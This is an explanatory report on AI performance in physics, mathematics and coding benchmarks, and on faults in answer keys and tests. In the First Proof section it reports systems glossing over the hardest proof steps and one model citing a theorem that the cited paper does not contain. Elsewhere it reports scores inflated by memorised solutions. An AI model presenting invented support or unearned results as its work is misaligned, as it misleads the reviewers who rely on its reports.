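**The nine-loop calculation.** In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve open problems from his old field. One was to calculate an amplitude for six particles in planar N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Physicists calculate amplitudes as a series of corrections called loops, each much harder than the last. Lance Dixon and colleagues had calculated this one to three loops in 2011 and eight in 2023.

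Two physicists at Anthropic gave the nine-loop case to Claude Fable 5.1. They described the problem in one sentence and afterwards asked only for progress updates every few hours, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Claude used the bootstrap method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with all the functions that could be the answer and uses physical requirements to rule out the wrong ones. Over several days, Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, each costing about $1,000 to $2,000. The two calculations agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, and Dixon verified the result.

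Claude worked with less guidance than the models in the other two projects, but it had the most complete method to follow. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel says he wanted a challenge that was hard because of the amount of computation, not because nobody knew how to do it. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, he describes the problem as having "a clear recipe" and notes that another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He had expected that keeping computing costs down would require a new technique, but it did not. At least 90% of the computing cost came from running the language model rather than from the calculation. Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article, and he did not inspect the model's logs, but Dixon's check of the result does not depend on them.

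### Problem choice and taste

People chose the problem in all three projects. Chandra and colleagues consider this the main reason agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their account, physicists build a theory, choose a question to ask about it, and turn that question into a calculation. Only the last step produces a problem with a checkable answer. When asked for new problems, agents tend to focus on details that physicists find uninteresting, so they seem to lack "taste".

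Chandra and colleagues also find agents poor at changing direction. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher can replace it with a simpler one that is still interesting. They say they base these views on their experience and conversations and cannot quantify them, and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

OpenProblemBench tests only part of this explanation. Astra changed direction on the ice problem, dropping several methods before finding one that worked, but it kept the same goal. Chandra and colleagues are concerned with choosing a new goal, which the benchmark does not reward. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash left one problem unsolved but proved the result for a modified version, which a physicist might have found just as interesting.

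People chose the 82 problems, so poor taste in problems also cannot explain why Astra failed on most of them. Many are very hard, and Astra may have failed on others because it had no reliable way to tell whether it was making progress. Gemini could discard hundreds of wrong formulas for cosmic strings because a program compared each one with known numbers. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) points out that inventing a score for an open-ended problem takes expertise and creativity. A physicist looking for the right model of a new material may have no such score until the work is nearly finished.

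These explanations lead to different predictions. If agents mainly lack a way to measure progress, they should do much better on open physics problems once an expert supplies a suitable check. If they lack taste, they may solve those problems but still propose dull ones of their own. Researchers could test this by asking physicists to rate a mix of problems proposed by agents and by other physicists, without telling them who proposed which.

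## How science tests differ from mathematics and coding tests

A physicist often has no quick way to tell whether a model's answer to a new problem is right. Checking is easier in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify a formal proof or run code without a stored solution. But many tests in both fields still rely on stored answers or hidden requirements, and reviewers have found about as many faults in some of them as in the physics sets.

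### One problem of each kind

Suppose a test asks for a proof that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. Either n or n + 1 is even, so their product is too. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the solver writes the claim and every step in formal notation. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Any valid proof passes, even one the test's author never thought of, so the test needs no answer key.

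Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal claim means what its author intended. For example, the claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on is true in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0. The left side is then 1 when n = 0, and the kernel would accept a disproof of the formal claim even though the intended claim is true.

A coding test might ask for a function that removes repeated entries from a list. The test program runs the function on [3, 1, 3, 2] and checks that it returns [3, 1, 2]. A function that returns [1, 2, 3] also removes the repeats, but it fails because the test's author wanted to keep the original order and forgot to mention it. If the only test list is [1, 1, 2], both functions pass, and so does one that always returns [1, 2].

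Now suppose a physics test asks for the velocity of a table tennis ball when it hits the ground after falling 20 meters. The textbook formula √(2gh) gives 19.8 meters per second, or 20 if the solver rounds the gravitational acceleration g to 10. The answer is −19.8 if upward counts as positive. With air resistance, the speed is

v = u · √(1 − exp(−2gh/u²))

where u is the speed at which air resistance balances the ball's weight. This gives about 8.6 meters per second for a standard ball, and anything from 8.4 to 9.3 for plausible values of the drag coefficient. No program can choose among these answers from the question alone. The author has to fix a sign convention, a precision and a model of the air, and the answer key is right only for those choices.

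### Formal proofs of open problems

Lean makes it possible to test models on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built such a test from 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

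A program called Comparator checks each submission against a trusted version of the conjecture. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the program accepts a submission only if the proof is of the identical statement and uses only permitted axioms. Otherwise a model could prove an easier statement or assume the conjecture. People must still check that the trusted version is right. For 17 problems without an existing Lean statement, Epoch AI generated one automatically, and Bloom compared each with the original problem.

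Formal proofs can also be far longer than written ones. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages, while the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model may therefore fail a Lean test even though it has found the mathematical argument.

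### FrontierMath and its wrong answers

Many mathematics tests avoid this burden by asking for a final answer instead of a proof, which makes them much more like the physics tests. The best-known of these for advanced mathematics is Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced it as a set of several hundred unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. None of the first six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

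Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short Python function.

In 2024, a second review of a random sample of FrontierMath problems found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the whole set, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The table is based on the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

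| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI had to remove a much larger share of the Tier 4 problems than of the others, although Tier 4 problems were not faulty more often. The 2024 estimate of the error rate may have been so low because reviewers then had to find mistakes by reading. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems, so reviewers could look for mistakes where a model's answer disagreed with the key.

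All scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Strong models all lose the same point when the answer key is wrong, so the error lowers their scores without changing the ranking much. PHYBench's ranking changed because its grader also penalised the way some models wrote their formulas.

At the June release, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The tiers no longer seem to separate easy from hard problems for this model, although the Tier 4 score is based on only 41 private problems and has a standard error of about 5 points. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks, listed in *AI in math*.

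OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI models' scores. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, does not have this access.

### First Proof: mathematicians as graders

A correct final answer does not show that a model could have proved it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) therefore posed ten questions that required proofs. Most came from lemmas, the intermediate results of larger works. The mathematicians had solved each question in roughly five pages or less but had not yet published the solutions.

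They released their solutions about a week later. They did not formally grade the attempts or control how much people helped the models. For some problems, OpenAI submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment.

For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours for ten new problems, with one attempt and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the proofs, at least two per proof, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without another review.

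| System | Main model | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing proof from at least one system, but no single system solved more than six. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved one more problem. It might have solved another, but a technical failure left it without a proof for a problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved.

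One of the problems shows why a stored answer would not have been enough. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p, so the kept weights add up to p on average. The task is to find every value of p for which the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the original weights are.

With three equal weights and a p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two weights have to survive. The probability of this is

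3p² − 2p³

which is less than p throughout this range. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.352. With two equal weights and a p between 1/2 and 1, both have to survive, and p² is also less than p. This leaves p = 1/2, p = 1 and the range up to 1/3. The last part is hard. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that the whole range may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

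ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second result appears to be new, and the proof passed. Two other systems tried to prove the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3. It may well hold there, but both proofs relied on lemmas that were missing from the works they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the lemmas. A grader that compared only the range of p with a plausible answer key would have accepted these two answers and rejected ProofCouncil's.

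The referees repeatedly found that systems wrote out routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. On a geometry problem written by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On TPBench, models had similarly filled gaps in physics derivations with results that seemed to come from memory.

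The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Systems could lose points for wrong proofs, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this penalty accounts for the work of reading them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. The problems were new, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is only a rough sign of progress.

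### TCS-Bench: a model reads the proofs

Specialists cannot read hundreds of proofs every time a company releases a model, so Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the 300 proof tasks in *TCS-BENCH*. The tasks come from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. Each task supplies definitions and earlier results from a conference paper and asks for the proof of one statement. The team can make a task harder by hiding a lemma, which the solver must then discover and prove.

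The judge consults the published proof and assesses each submission four times. A proof passes if at least three verdicts are positive. On 100 proofs that experts had labelled, half of them wrong, the judge was right more than 90% of the time. But Paparas and colleagues appear to have tuned the judge's instructions on the same proofs, so it may do worse on new ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.6 Pro 68%. Colosseum, an internal Google system that combines Gemini models, scored 71%. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good proofs and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, a system that proves a share q of the statements receives a score of

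0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If a grader misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a perfect system would score 90%. A score of 71% would mean a true success rate of about 76%, and a score of 30% would mean about 25%, so grading errors make systems look more alike than they are. Using the proof checker Lean would remove these errors, but each solver would have to write a formal proof.

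### SWE-bench Verified: software repairs as tests

SWE-bench uses repairs that programmers have already made to 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or a missing feature, and the code as it was before the repair. Its changes must pass tests that failed on the old code, as well as older tests checking that everything else still works. The model does not see any of these tests.

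OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and in 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which companies widely used to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had rechecked the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

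In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One issue, for example, was a request for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data it expects. The tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the issue, so a repair with any other function name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked features that the task did not describe. For one of these, a programmer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

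A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%. The highest score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark left little room for improvement. But models also passed some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning included a detail it remembered from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got its own models and those of two other companies to reproduce the original fixes or task descriptions. The scores therefore included some successes due to contamination.

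OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The best model had passed 587 of the 731 public tasks (80.3%). Engineers judged 249 of the tasks to be broken. Even if the model passed all 482 others, at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete repair, so faults can raise scores as well as lower them. The physics audit mostly reviewed failures and would have missed most faults that raise scores.

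### Did models lag behind in physics?

In 2025, models that did well in mathematics and programming seemed much weaker in physics. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75% in August. GPT-5, without tools, solved only 5.7% of CritPt's challenges and 30% of CMT-Benchmark. But the olympiad is for school pupils, so comparing it with CritPt can't separate the effect of the field from that of the level. FrontierMath is closer to CritPt in level. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of its problems at least once, but this figure combines many models and attempts.

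Faulty physics problems explain part of the gap, but how much depends on the benchmark. Reviewers found faults in 30 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 problems. If all 15 of GPT-5's correct answers were to the 20 sound problems, it solved 75% of them. On CritPt, reviewers found faults in 21 of 56 challenges. If the same share of the whole set was faulty and GPT-5 failed every faulty challenge, it still solved only about 9% of the sound ones. Unless the grader also rejected many correct answers, most of GPT-5's failures on CritPt were real.

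Faults in the tests lowered scores in mathematics as well as science, so they do not necessarily explain a difference between the fields. Evaluators ran Claude Fable 5 on corrected sets in both fields, so its corrected scores can be compared.

| Benchmark | Faulty problems | Claude Fable 5 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 43% | 75.6% |
| CritPt | 38% | 78.2% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 60% | 85.2% |
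| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 43% | 87% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 38% | 88% |

Fable 5's physics scores are 2 to 12 points below its FrontierMath scores. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and nobody has shown that the problems are equally hard. So any remaining lag on closed-ended physics problems was small by mid-2026. The size of the lag in 2025 is unclear because neither audit retested that year's models.

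Mathematics and programming do not always improve together. Epoch AI rates GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but below it in software engineering. Physics could also differ from both, for reasons such as what a company emphasises in training.

The contrast is greater on open problems. In August 2026 OpenAI published proofs of ten results by an early version of Astra, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. By 29 October, 17 of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures had been settled, many of them by a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Physics has no comparable list of solved problems, and the agents in the Yale trial fully solved none of their problems.

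But lists of successes do not show how often models fail. OpenAI said each of the ten results cost under $2,000 but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried (Willison 2026, a software developer's blog). With a limit of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. On OpenProblemBench, Astra did better in physics than in mathematics, where the set included more famous conjectures.

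Part of the contrast therefore probably comes from how easily people can check the results. Astra solved one Erdős problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three. Comparator rejected the failures, so nobody had to read them. A physicist with four conflicting derivations usually has to work through all of them. Automatic checks also help in training, since a company can reward a model for each correct solution, as Abouzaid and colleagues note about problems with final answers. This could cause models to actually lag in the parts of physics where correctness is hard to check.

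Lean does not establish whether a result is new, however, because its kernel accepts any valid formal proof, including a proof of a known result. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

### Choosing a model of the world

Hard tests in mathematics, coding and science can all suffer from wrong answer keys, unstated requirements and leaked solutions. Mathematicians can avoid needing an answer key by asking for formal proofs, and programmers can add tests for the behavior they want. Science has the particular difficulty of choosing equations that describe the real situation. The proof checker Lean could confirm that a ball dropped from rest with a constant acceleration of 9.81 meters per second squared reaches 19.8 meters per second after 20 meters,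 but it could not confirm that a table tennis ball falls this way.

An author can remove the ambiguity by telling the solver to ignore air resistance. The answer key's 19.8 is then correct, although a real ball would land at less than half that speed. But the question no longer tests whether the solver would have considered air resistance without being told.
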